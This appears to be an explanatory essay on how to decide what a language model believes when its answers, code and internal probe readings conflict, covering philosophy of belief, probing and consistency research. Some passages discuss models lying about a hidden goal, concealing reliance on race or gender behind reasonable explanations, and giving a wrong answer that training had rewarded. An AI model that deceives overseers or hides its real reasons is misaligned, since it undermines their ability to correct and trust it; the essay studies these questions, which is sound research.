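# Which of a Language Model's Inconsistent Answers Should Count as What It Believes

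## The problem and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it to predict the next word across a very large body of writing, then train it further to give the kinds of answers people prefer. Models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini answer factual questions, write software and make decisions for users. People routinely explain a model's actions by its beliefs, for example by saying that it created a file because it thought the original was missing. This kind of explanation is harder to give when a model's answers, its work and its internal state suggest different beliefs about the same fact. Philosophers, AI safety researchers and people who study the insides of neural networks have all tried to say which of these should count as what the model believes, but they have not settled the question.

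As a working definition, a belief is a state that represents something as true and guides what the model says and does. Whether language models have any such states is part of the question.

### An invented case

Suppose someone asks a model how hot the oven should be for a cake, and it answers 450°F, though most recipes call for 350°F. In a fresh conversation, the same person asks for a program to run a smart oven, and the model writes one that sets the oven to 350°F for cakes. A researcher then gives the model the sentence "The usual temperature for baking a cake is 450°F" and applies a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numbers. The probe scores the sentence as false. This combination of results is invented, but the temperatures and the smart oven come from a real experiment in *Believe It or Not* (2025), in which Slocum, Minder and colleagues trained a model to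 treat 450°F as standard.

If the answer is what the model believes, then the model has a false belief about cakes and reported it faithfully. The oven program then needs some other explanation. Perhaps the model reproduced a number that appears in many recipes.

Suppose instead that the probe is correct. Then the model represented the 450°F claim as false and asserted it anyway. *Did you lie?* (2026) defines a lie as a statement the speaker believes is false when making it, and by that definition the answer is a lie.

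It is harder to reach a verdict from the oven program. Starting from it treats conduct as the test of belief, but answering a question is also conduct, so the model's conduct is inconsistent. One piece of behaviour depends on 350°F and another on 450°F. No single state seems to guide both, so the natural conclusion is that the model has no settled view about cakes.

Counting the program and the probe as two votes against the answer does not settle what the model believes. The probe scored one sentence as false, but it did not score 350°F, and a model could represent both temperatures as wrong. Counting votes also assumes that the program and the probe reading depend on the same underlying state, which nobody has shown.

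### From text to an answer

The way a language model processes text helps explain how one system can produce all three results. The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Within each layer, an operation called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network processes each token's vector separately. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in". The vector for "Orleans" takes in information from "New", and each later vector takes in information from the tokens before it. By the last layer, the vector for "in" has to contain everything relevant to predicting "Louisiana", because the prediction depends on that vector alone.

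Each layer adds to what it receives and does not start afresh. In the account that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give, the update for one token at one layer is a sum:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The vectors at every layer and token are the model's activations, also called hidden states. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The program then picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. One run, from the input to the next token, is called a forward pass.

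Softmax turns the difference between two tokens' logits into the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose "350" and "450" are the only possible answers, and the logit for 350 is higher by 2. Then 350 is *e*² times as probable, about 7.4 to 1, and the model will still produce 450 in roughly one draw out of eight. A person who asks once and gets 450 may be seeing the less likely answer from a model that strongly favors 350. Researchers therefore often record the logit margin, the difference between the logits of two candidate answers such as YES and NO, as well as the model's answer.

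A model can contradict itself by chance, but the more interesting contradictions arise when the earlier text changes. Training fixes the model's weights, the numbers that define its computations, but its activations, the vectors it computes, depend on every token that came before. The same weights can therefore produce different answers after different text. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, point out that a model can state that the Earth orbits the Sun and then, in the role of Aristotle, assert the opposite. When they prompted models to play historical figures, the models' statements changed a good deal but the probe readings changed little, so the models seemed to be acting.

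Other contexts seem to change what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's Gemini, in the instructions that open a conversation, that it was a different model called Qwen. They found it very difficult to talk Gemini out of this. An instruction to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, and they take this as a sign that the first prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself, rather than just being obeyed. This inference rests on behaviour alone and could be wrong, but it is reason enough to doubt the common assumption that what a model believes in one conversation is what it believes in the next.

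Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, complicates things further. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a model that must answer at once has to fit all its work into them. If it writes down intermediate steps, later passes can read them, and, as *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) explains, those steps no longer have to fit inside the activations of a single pass. The content of the written steps matters. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) derives a limit on what a model can do in one pass, and padding the prompt with filler tokens does not lift it, because filler records nothing that the model has worked out.

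Written reasoning also becomes part of the model's context, so it can shape the view the model then reports. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had just written. For some cases, then, it may be better to attribute a belief to the weights together with a particular stretch of text than to the weights alone.

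### Probes and AUROC

A probe computes a score from activations alone, without using the text itself. Here, the score is for whether a statement is true. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number in the vector by its own weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Researchers choose the weights using statements they already know to be true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein compare using a probe to working out from a brain scan whether someone considering a claim accepts it.

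A probe that does well shows that the activations contain information separating the true statements in the test from the false ones, but not that the model uses that information.

Papers usually report how well a probe does as an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, suppose a lie detector gives three lies the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest answers the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

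AUROC measures how well a probe ranks many cases, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 can still be wrong about a single case, such as this cake. AUROC also doesn't account for how rare the positive cases are. Suppose a detector performs respectably at some chosen cut-off, catching 90% of lies and wrongly flagging 5% of honest answers. If only ten of 10,000 answers are lies, it will flag nine lies and about 500 honest answers.

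### Three kinds of evidence

The cake case has three kinds of evidence, and nearly all the research on what models believe uses at least one of them. Direct questions ask for the fact itself, outside any task, and include follow-up challenges such as "are you sure?" Downstream use is behaviour that depends on the fact when the prompt doesn't ask for it, such as an inference, a piece of code or a decision. Internal representations are whatever probes and similar tools recover from the activations. Slocum and colleagues use nearly the same categories to test an implanted fact. They check whether the model applies the fact in related tasks, whether it keeps asserting the fact under pressure, and whether its activations for the fact resemble those for ordinary truths.

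A person's conduct often settles a conflict of this kind. If a man swears the ice is safe but then walks around the pond, his detour shows that he doesn't believe it is safe. Smith and colleagues argue that conduct is much weaker evidence of what a language model believes, because acting and speaking are not clearly distinct for a model in a conversation. The oven program is more text, produced by the same process that produced "450°F". They suggest that models that operate tools and take real actions might offer better evidence, though they expect those cases to be hard to interpret too.

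Evidence of a single kind can also conflict, as when a model gives contradictory direct answers within one response. The system card (a developer's published report on a model) for Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Opus 4.6 describes episodes during training that it calls "answer thrashing". In one, the model repeatedly computed 24 as the area in a geometry problem but wrote 48. It complained that it kept typing 48 by accident, derived 24 once more, and gave 48 as its final answer. Training had wrongly rewarded 48 on that problem, and Anthropic, using tools that read the model's activations, found signs of a memorised "48" while the model was still processing the question. Anthropic did not see distressed episodes like this in ordinary pilot use. Still, anyone who thinks a model's belief is simply what it says needs a way to decide which of the conflicting statements in that transcript counts.

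A model can also rely on a claim in one task and reject it in another. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model applied this false law when solving physics problems, yet it could identify the law as false when asked to find the errors in a passage that stated it. Probe results can also conflict. Herrmann and Levinstein recount that some early probes separated true sentences from false ones quite well, but their accuracy fell to around chance when the test included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". And when a probe does distinguish an implanted claim from ordinary truths, disbelief is only one possible reason. Slocum and colleagues note that the training documents may have left some other mark on the activations, unrelated to truth.

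The best current models are more consistent than all this might suggest. Smolin and Wilder gave a range of models several hundred cases, which covered kidney disease screening, a game of hidden roles and the results of social science experiments. For each case, they posed sixteen differently framed questions and decisions, then tried to predict a model's responses from a single number representing its degree of belief. This worked well for highly capable models, with scores of roughly 0.8 to 0.95 on a measure that extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values. Weaker models were much less predictable. However, none of these set-ups gave the model a reason to misreport, and the choice of evidence matters most when it has one.

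### Why the choice matters

The most obvious reason to care is that we want to predict what the model will do. Someone forecasting what temperature it will put in a cookbook has to decide whether to extrapolate from the answer or from the oven program, because the two lead to different forecasts.

A developer who wants to correct the model faces a similar choice. If the model is mistaken, the fix is to teach it that the answer is 350°F. If it already has that answer but something else pushes its output to 450°F, more teaching may leave the cause in place. The thrashing episode was the second kind of case, since the model could already work out the right area and the error came from rewarding the wrong one.

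Researchers use the term latent knowledge for information that a model has but does not report. Extracting this knowledge matters a great deal when people cannot check the answer themselves, and little when they can, as with a cake recipe. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates and explains its recommendations. The explanations might be reasonable even though the model relies on race or gender, and an employer who had only the explanations would have no good way to find out.

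Finally, telling a lie from an error requires a view about belief, because the words alone may not differ. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) worked with two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal, though only one of them has it and is lying. They concede that it is difficult to say in general whether a model believes a claim, so they accept any one of three signs: clear evidence for the claim earlier in the conversation, the model's answer once researchers remove any pressure to say otherwise (neutral elicitation), or training that the model could not have done well on without learning the claim.

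The cake example shows that these signs can differ widely. A model could hardly learn to predict the world's recipes without learning that the right temperature is 350°F, so the sign from training implies that the model believes this and that its answer of 450°F was a knowing falsehood. Neutral elicitation doesn't support that conclusion, because nobody had pressured the model, so the person's question was already neutral, and the model answered 450°F.

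## What theories of belief say about conflicting evidence

People also say one thing and do another without lying, and philosophers have built much of their thinking about belief around such cases. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010) describes a hypothetical driver, Ben, who reads in an email that the bridge on his route to work will close for a month. He understands at once that he needs another route, but on each of the next two days he drives toward the closed bridge anyway. Philosophers disagree about what Ben believes as he drives, and their accounts also lead to different conclusions about what a model believes when it answers 450°F but writes 350°F in code.

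### Belief as a stored representation

Representationalists hold that believing something means having an internal representation of it that plays the right role in the mind. Jerry Fodor pictured these roles as "boxes", so that the same mental sentence is a belief in one box and a desire in another. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) defend a version in which minds store beliefs as literally as computers store data. On their view, a person can store a belief without retrieving it, so Ben believes that the bridge is closed but fails to retrieve that belief while driving. They also think that a mind keeps several separate stores, which lets contradictory beliefs persist side by side and drive different behaviour.

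The cake model might store both temperatures, with the question retrieving one and the coding task the other. Or it might store only 350°F and have a trained habit of saying "450". Representationalism is compatible with both possibilities, but it implies that which one is true depends on what is inside the model. For people, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest looking at reaction times. Someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should confirm it faster than the claim that there are fewer than 127, which they have to infer. That test doesn't carry over directly to a language model, because a forward pass runs through the same layers in both cases.

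A representation found by a probe is not necessarily a belief, even though probing seems a natural method for a representationalist. Schwitzgebel points out that the early visual system contains representations that nobody believes, and that the main representationalist theories require a belief to be integrated with much of the rest of the mind. The probe's result on the 450°F sentence would therefore bear on what the model believes only if the state it reads also influences the model's inferences and actions.

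Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's case for representations draws on experiments such as card sorting. People told to make a pile of spades and clubs are faster and make fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of non-diamonds and non-hearts. The same cards belong in the pile either way, so a disposition to sort one set is a disposition to sort the other. The difference lies in the form in which people represent the task. Two prompts could likewise make a model behave differently because of their form, even if its beliefs about cakes stay the same.

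### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Dispositionalists identify a belief with a set of tendencies to act, speak, reason and feel. In Gilbert Ryle's example, believing that the ice is dangerously thin includes saying so, drawing conclusions from it, skating warily and warning other people. Someone may have only some of these tendencies. *In-Between Believing* (Schwitzgebel, 2001) calls this an "in-between state of belief", where it is not quite accurate to say that the person believes something or that they fail to believe it.

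He compares this to a computer that is stable except just after a print job. "Yes, it's stable" is a fair answer to a child who wants to play games on a plane, but not to a friend who needs to print a dissertation. A careful description would only give the conditions under which the computer crashes. Likewise, a careful description of the cake model would only give what it does when someone asks, when it writes code, and so on. Shorter answers can still be useful. Someone about to ask the model for a recipe might as well treat it as believing 450°F, and someone about to run its oven program might treat it as believing 350°F.

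Schwitzgebel defends this view against four others, using the case of Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but reacts to her black students as if they were less bright. Some philosophers go by her considered judgment and call her an egalitarian, while David Hunter goes by her everyday conduct. Darrell Rowbottom holds that her belief shifts with the context, and Brie Gertler holds that she has both beliefs at once. Schwitzgebel replies that judgment and habit are too mixed up in real minds for belief to depend on only one of them. He objects that Rowbottom's account doesn't explain what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. He finds the claim that she has both beliefs confusing unless someone specifies in which respects she holds each, and specifying that amounts to giving the in-between answer.

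These views are harder to apply to the cake evidence than to Juliet's case. Juliet's speech is reflective, while her reactions are automatic. But a model may produce "450°F" in a few forward passes and write the program only after pages of reasoning, so a philosopher who favors considered judgment could treat the program as better evidence of what the model believes.

Dispositionalists also have to account for deliberate misreporting. A skater who would enjoy watching others fall through the ice doesn't warn them, so his silence is no evidence that he thinks the ice is safe. Similarly, a model with a reason to mislead could say "450°F", and that answer wouldn't be evidence against its believing 350°F. But Schwitzgebel insists that such excuses have limits, since otherwise they could be used to defend any claim about what someone believes. Nobody gave the cake model a reason to mislead, so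 anyone who excuses its answer as a lie needs separate evidence of a motive.

The account's main weakness is that it explains little about causes. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, explains that Schwitzgebel himself calls it superficial, because it identifies belief with surface patterns, whereas "deep" accounts identify belief with whatever produces those patterns. A good description of the pattern may be enough to forecast what a model will do, but a developer who wants to correct the model needs the cause. A probe reading could help find that cause even if it didn't help predict the model's conduct.

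### Belief as the best interpretation

Interpretationists start from the idea that we talk about beliefs to make sense of and predict behaviour. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes a method for doing this. The interpreter treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett counts a system as a believer in the fullest sense if this method reliably predicts its behaviour across a great many cases.

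Dennett's method for attributing beliefs starts by assuming that the agent has no contradictory beliefs, and relaxes that assumption only where it has to. It also starts by assuming that the agent's beliefs are true. Dennett gives the example of a man in a bar who called a biologist to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds. Dennett thinks it would take some explanation to convince anyone that the man really believed they were.

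A model trained on the world's recipes ought to believe 350°F, so an interpreter would attribute that belief by default. But 450°F is also plausible if researchers trained the model on documents that treat it as standard, as in the experiment by Slocum and colleagues. The model may believe 350°F and have learned to say "450" when asked, in which case its baking schedules and energy estimates should fit 350°F. Or it may believe 450°F and have copied a familiar number into the program, in which case they should fit 450°F wherever there is no stock figure to copy. New tasks can distinguish these hypotheses, and on this account there is no fact about the model's belief beyond what such tasks can reveal.

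Donald Davidson held that a subject must be coherent to have beliefs at all. As Herrmann and Levinstein report his view, an interpreter can make sense of a subject only by taking it to be right about most things, and isolated "beliefs" that don't fit with the others are not really beliefs. A single contradiction about cakes would not disqualify a model, but contradictions on every subject would. This is why it matters that Smolin and Wilder could predict capable models well from a single degree of belief per case. They grant that a sceptic could accept all their predictions and still deny that the models believe anything.

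### Beliefs indexed to tasks

This leaves open whether one set of beliefs has to explain everything a subject does. David Lewis thought it didn't, based on his own mistake about Princeton, which he describes in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He had believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. *Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan, 2021) adds behaviour to the case: Lewis on the street points across it to show which way is north, and Lewis on the train points along the tracks. No single consistent map explains both gestures. Each gesture seems to come from a belief, though, and Egan sees no good reason to say that one of them comes from something else.

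Fragmentation is the view that different sets of beliefs guide a person's actions on different occasions. It also applies to failures of recall. In Egan's example, Lucille can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but when asked whether the name was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course." Both questions require the same information, but she can access it only when asked the second.

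Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, record such differences in an "access table". Each row pairs a kind of choice situation, which they call an elicitation condition, with the information the subject can use in it. A table for the cake model would begin like this:

| Elicitation condition | Information the model can use |
|---|---|
| Someone asks for the usual temperature | Cakes bake at 450°F |
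| Someone asks for a smart-oven program | Cakes bake at 350°F |

The table has no row for the probe, because reading a model's activations doesn't put the model in a choice situation. The table also doesn't show which row gives the model's real belief. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), a later paper by the same two philosophers, puts a full set of probabilities in each row, so that the agent can act sensibly given the probabilities in the row for its situation.

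Elga and Rayo keep their tables neutral about mechanism, so one table could describe two alien species with entirely different brains. This makes the tables convenient for comparing people with language models. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that this kind of fragmentation only restates the data unless separate stores explain it. That is a real danger, because a table with a row for every prompt would just list the model's replies. To avoid this, Elga and Rayo make the rows fine enough to capture the differences in behaviour but coarse enough to show a system. Two rows explain something if the model gives 450°F however the question is worded and 350°F in every kind of code, but not if its answer changes with each rewording.

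### Four standards for a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that methods designed for people will find stable beliefs in a language model. An economist can encourage people to report what they think by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive money and may have no desire for it. But researchers can read and alter every number the model computes. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false and helps to determine the output. They set four standards for such a tag, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

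Accuracy requires the tag to be mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. This is required because true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well, and a tag whose errors made no difference to performance couldn't explain that. The requirement rules out a tag that is unrelated to the facts, but not one that marks sentences as "true and easy to verify online", because researchers can only test sentences whose truth is settled, and the true ones among those are also easy to verify online.

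Coherence requires the method's tags to be consistent with each other. If "Paris is in France" counts as true, its negation should count as false, and rewording a sentence should not change its tag. The method must also work on compounds such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". These requirements rule out signals that depend on a sentence's wording, a fault that Levinstein and Herrmann found in some early probes. Researchers can check coherence without knowing the facts. For example, exactly one of "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and "The number of stars in the Milky Way is odd" should count as true. But a method that tags sentences by whether most Westerners believe them can pass the same checks, so coherence can't single out truth either.

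Uniformity requires that one way of reading a model's internal tag for truth work across subjects, from the sizes of numbers to the locations of cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard serves the people doing the measuring, since a model could track truth by different means in different subjects. Such a model would have beliefs of a sort but no single representation of them. They see weak evidence against uniformity, because the direction in activation space that marks truth seems to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

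Finally, the model has to use its representation of what is true. In one illustration, a researcher alters the activations so that the model represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, then asks what to take out in the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper over an umbrella, it was probably relying on the representation. This standard excludes information in the activations that has no effect on what the model does. It is also the hardest to check, because true beliefs help a model both to inform and to deceive, and it would use them in opposite ways.

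The probe in the cake case has met none of these standards yet. It would need to score 350°F as true, score "is not 450°F" as true, and be as accurate on other subjects. A researcher could then push the representation of the 450°F claim toward "true" and see whether the oven program changes. If the program changed but the spoken answer stayed the same, the probe would have found something that guides the model's code, but the source of the spoken answer would still be unknown.

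### Whether models ought to be consistent

Herrmann and Levinstein use coherence to decide whether a state is a belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask instead whether an incoherent model is irrational, as a person with contradictory beliefs is, or arational, as a toaster is. The norms of reason don't apply to something arational.

Hofweber and colleagues base their argument on what a state is supposed to do. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas imagining oneself as the head chef of a French restaurant isn't defective, even though it represents something equally false. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text have the function of helping it predict, and they serve that function even when they represent the world wrongly, provided the predictions are good. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that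 such a model has no beliefs, even if it contains a detailed and accurate model of the world. Nothing requires the model to be consistent either, because its training text contradicts itself.

Further training can change this. If people reward a model for truthful answers, its states can acquire the function of being true, and then they can be beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues say the same can happen in models that perceive the world through a camera and in models whose developers deliberately chose true text for training. They acknowledge the difficulty that human raters reward answers they believe to be true, whether or not those answers are true.

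If a model's degrees of belief are meant to match the truth, an argument from the philosopher James Joyce shows why they should obey the laws of probability. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to "cakes bake at 350°F" and 0.6 to its negation. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances from the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Whichever claim is true, the model scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Giving each claim 0.5 would score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, which is more accurate in either case. Joyce proved that for any set of degrees that violates the laws of probability, there is a set that obeys them and is more accurate whichever claims are true.

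To apply this to a model, Hofweber and colleagues define its degree of belief in a claim as the probability that it assents when asked, divided by the probability that it either assents or dissents. A model that answers yes 60% of the time, no 20% of the time and gives neither answer the rest of the time has a degree of belief of 0.75. They note that this captures only the belief a model reveals, so it fails for a model that lies. This measure counts the cake model as believing its answer of 450°F, so it can't be used to tell whether that answer was honest.

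They also hold that the coherence norms apply to a model however it acquired its beliefs. If researchers train it to believe 450°F, it ought to make the oven program match. If it doesn't, it is not necessarily irrational, because it is also supposed to reproduce its contradictory training text and may be doing so successfully. With ordinary training data, it is hard to tell whether a model is being irrational or reproducing contradictions in the text.

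### The sceptical case

Some sceptics would reject the whole discussion. Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model has no real knowledge because it only predicts which words come next. Herrmann and Levinstein, who quote him, reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people track the truth in many areas because doing so helped them reproduce. Similarly, a model might track the truth because that helps it predict text.

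The reply works against Shanahan's inference but not against Hofweber and colleagues, who grant that a text predictor may represent the world accurately but deny that its representations are beliefs. Evolution raises a different problem for their argument. If truth can become the proper standard for human states because tracking it helped people survive, it is unclear why it can't become the standard for a model's states because tracking it helped with prediction. They could answer that a false state that aids prediction isn't defective, but they also say that a false belief is defective even when it benefits the person who has it. Unless the two cases differ in some other way, it seems better to ask whether a state is accurate and in use than what its purpose is.

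Shanahan has also described chat models as playing characters, and on that view the model says "450°F" because the answer suits its character. This fits the historical role-play experiments of Sturgeon and colleagues, where the statements changed much more than the probe readings. It explains the cake example less well, because the same helpful assistant seems to have both answered the question and written the program. Playing a character well also requires information about the world, so anyone who holds the role-play view still has to explain what that information is and whether the model believes it.

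### Which entity holds the belief

Two people who disagree don't contradict themselves, so the verdict on the cake also depends on how many believers there are. Smolin and Wilder list the candidates for the believer that philosophers such as David Chalmers have discussed: the weights, a single conversation (the weights together with a particular text), and a persona that the model takes on.

If the weights hold the beliefs, the answer, the program and the probe reading all come from one believer, which contradicts itself. If each conversation has its own beliefs, there is no conflict, because the answer and the program came from separate conversations and the probe reading came from a third text. If personas hold the beliefs, an Aristotle persona that denies that the Earth orbits the Sun doesn't contradict the assistant persona that affirms it, but the assistant's two cake temperatures still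 conflict. None of these views removes the contradiction in the answer-thrashing episode, where one assistant in one conversation kept deriving 24 and writing 48.

Human belief offers little guidance on a model's conflicting answers. When someone acts on different beliefs on Monday and Tuesday, a theorist who gives them a single set of beliefs at any one time has to find a plausible series of updates leading from the first to the second. Egan thinks there are plenty of cases where no such series exists, and counts them in favor of fragmentation. Two fresh conversations with a model start from the same weights, and neither carries over anything from the other, so a difference between their answers is not a change of mind.

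What a model believes in one conversation is, in practice, considerable evidence of what it believes in the next. Treating every conversation as a separate believer would rule out using that evidence, which is also the problem with giving an access table too many rows. Smolin and Wilder could partly predict a model's decisions from views it had reported after a separate piece of reasoning about the same case, although views from the same piece of reasoning generally worked better. Some beliefs therefore seem to belong mostly to the weights and others to the conversation. A researcher has to find out which kind a belief is before calling anything a lie, because neutral elicitation in one conversation can expose a lie told in another only if the belief was present in both.

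## How answers change with the wording of the question

The cake model has so far given one direct answer, 450°F. But people can ask for the temperature in many ways, such as "How hot should the oven be for a cake?" or "At what temperature do you bake a cake?" A model can answer each wording differently, so its direct answer is a set of answers. If they disagree, there is no single answer to compare with the oven program or the probe.

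### Counting agreement

The usual measure of consistency compares answers in pairs. With *n* wordings there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and the score is the share of them that agree:

consistency = agreeing pairs ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)/2]

Suppose the cake model answers 450°F to four wordings and 350°F to a fifth. Six of the ten pairs of answers agree, so its consistency is 60%, even though four of the five answers are the same.

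Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, applied this measure to ParaRel, their collection of 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact. For example, the model had to complete both "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on". BERT-large, a leading model of the time, gave matching answers for 61.1% of pairs. It completed 48.1% of facts correctly in their standard wording, but only 29.5% correctly in every wording. A program that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact was 100% consistent and was right 23.1% of the time. Agreement across wordings therefore isn't enough to show that a model has a view about a particular fact.

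Newer models' answers still depend on the wording of the question. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen of these models without random sampling, so that only the wording could change the answer. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, answered 38.3% of a set of hard factual questions correctly in their original wording and averaged 37.4% across all the wordings. The averages are close because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. The model answered only 25.0% of the questions correctly in every wording, and 49.2% correctly in at least one.

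Faghih and colleagues treat the 49.2% as an approximate upper bound on GPT-4.1's latent knowledge. It can overstate what the model knows, because each extra wording gives a guessing model another chance to be right. They tried to recover the missing knowledge by having models rephrase each question several times before answering. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8%. The older GPT-3.5's rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers also rose, from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined to answer far less often. Much of its gain could have come from guessing. The 25.0% can understate what GPT-4.1 knows, since a model that answers one wording and declines another hasn't contradicted itself.

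In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rephrase questions in ways that made another model answer wrongly. The rephraser got no reward if a judge model found that the meaning had changed. Depending on the question set and the version of the rephraser, a single rephrasing made GPT-5 answer wrongly on 4.5% to 9.9% of the questions it had originally got right. With five rephrasings, at least one did so on 12% to 26% of them. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the figure with five rephrasings was 66% to 86%. Some of the original correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which any new wording could easily change, and users don't choose their words to cause errors. Even so, GPT-5 kept its correct answers far more reliably than Qwen2.5-7B.

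There is less evidence on later models. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5 and four other recent models each gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of ten pairs of moral scenarios. But ten pairs are too few to estimate a rate, and the test covered moral verdicts rather than recalled facts. Newer models are not always more consistent. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) compared the facts that models gave to people from different demographic groups. GPT-5 was among the three most consistent models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the older Claude Haiku 3.5.

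Some of this fragility is visible in the model's activations. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, recorded the activations just before a model answered, for the same fact in different wordings, formats, contexts and languages. They subtracted the shift that each kind of change caused across all facts, then measured how far each fact's activations still moved. Among facts that Qwen2.5-7B first answered correctly, it was right under a new kind of change 83.8% of the time for those with steadier activations, against 66.3% for the rest. This is a correlation, and it might arise because familiar facts have both steadier activations and more reliable answers. Even so, two answers that are equally correct on one prompt can differ in how much a researcher should infer from them.

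### The reversal curse

Some rewordings swap what the question gives and what it asks for. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, but always with the name first or always with the description first. Other facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed. The researchers then asked for the description given the name, and for the name given the description.

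| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When asked the reversed questions, the models gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set, so there was no sign of weak knowledge that a better prompt might have brought out. Models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so the failure comes from what training stores rather than an inability to infer the reverse.

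The same pattern appeared with real people. Berglund and colleagues collected 1,573 pairs in which GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, then gave it the parent's name and asked for the child. It named the child for 33% of the pairs, even though they asked each question ten times and counted one correct reply as success. For example, GPT-4 named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. Their explanation, that few texts mention the parent first, is a conjecture because nobody outside OpenAI could check the training data.

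A fair test needs a fact that can be reversed. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two ends of a sentence doesn't always give a valid inverse. For example, "a whale is a mammal" is true, but a model would be wrong to conclude that "a mammal is a whale."

The training method explains much of the failure. A model learning to predict the next word from "Daphne Barrington is the director of" practices producing the film from the name, but not the name from the film. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the problem persists even after trillions of words of training because of Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few items account for most mentions and most items are rare. A rare fact may never appear in the other order. *An Analysis and Mitigation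 of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama, trained to predict the next word, scored 0%.

But a model that passes the reversed test may have learned two facts instead of one. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models with some words hidden, which raised accuracy on reversed questions about invented celebrities from near zero to 45% or 86%, depending on the model. Accuracy fell back to zero when training never required the model to predict the name. In one of the models, the activations for a fact and its reverse were about as far apart as those for unrelated facts. A simple classifier also failed to identify the step from a fact to its reverse. A more complicated link could exist, but the results are consistent with the models storing each direction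 separately.

The reversal curse persists in models trained on facts in only one direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues (2026) found it in Google's Gemma 3 with ordinary training. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, needed specially designed training data to raise a small model's accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 50%. The largest models' training data probably includes most famous facts in both orders, which would hide the problem. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) still lists rare facts and reversed questions among the cases where models are likely to fail.

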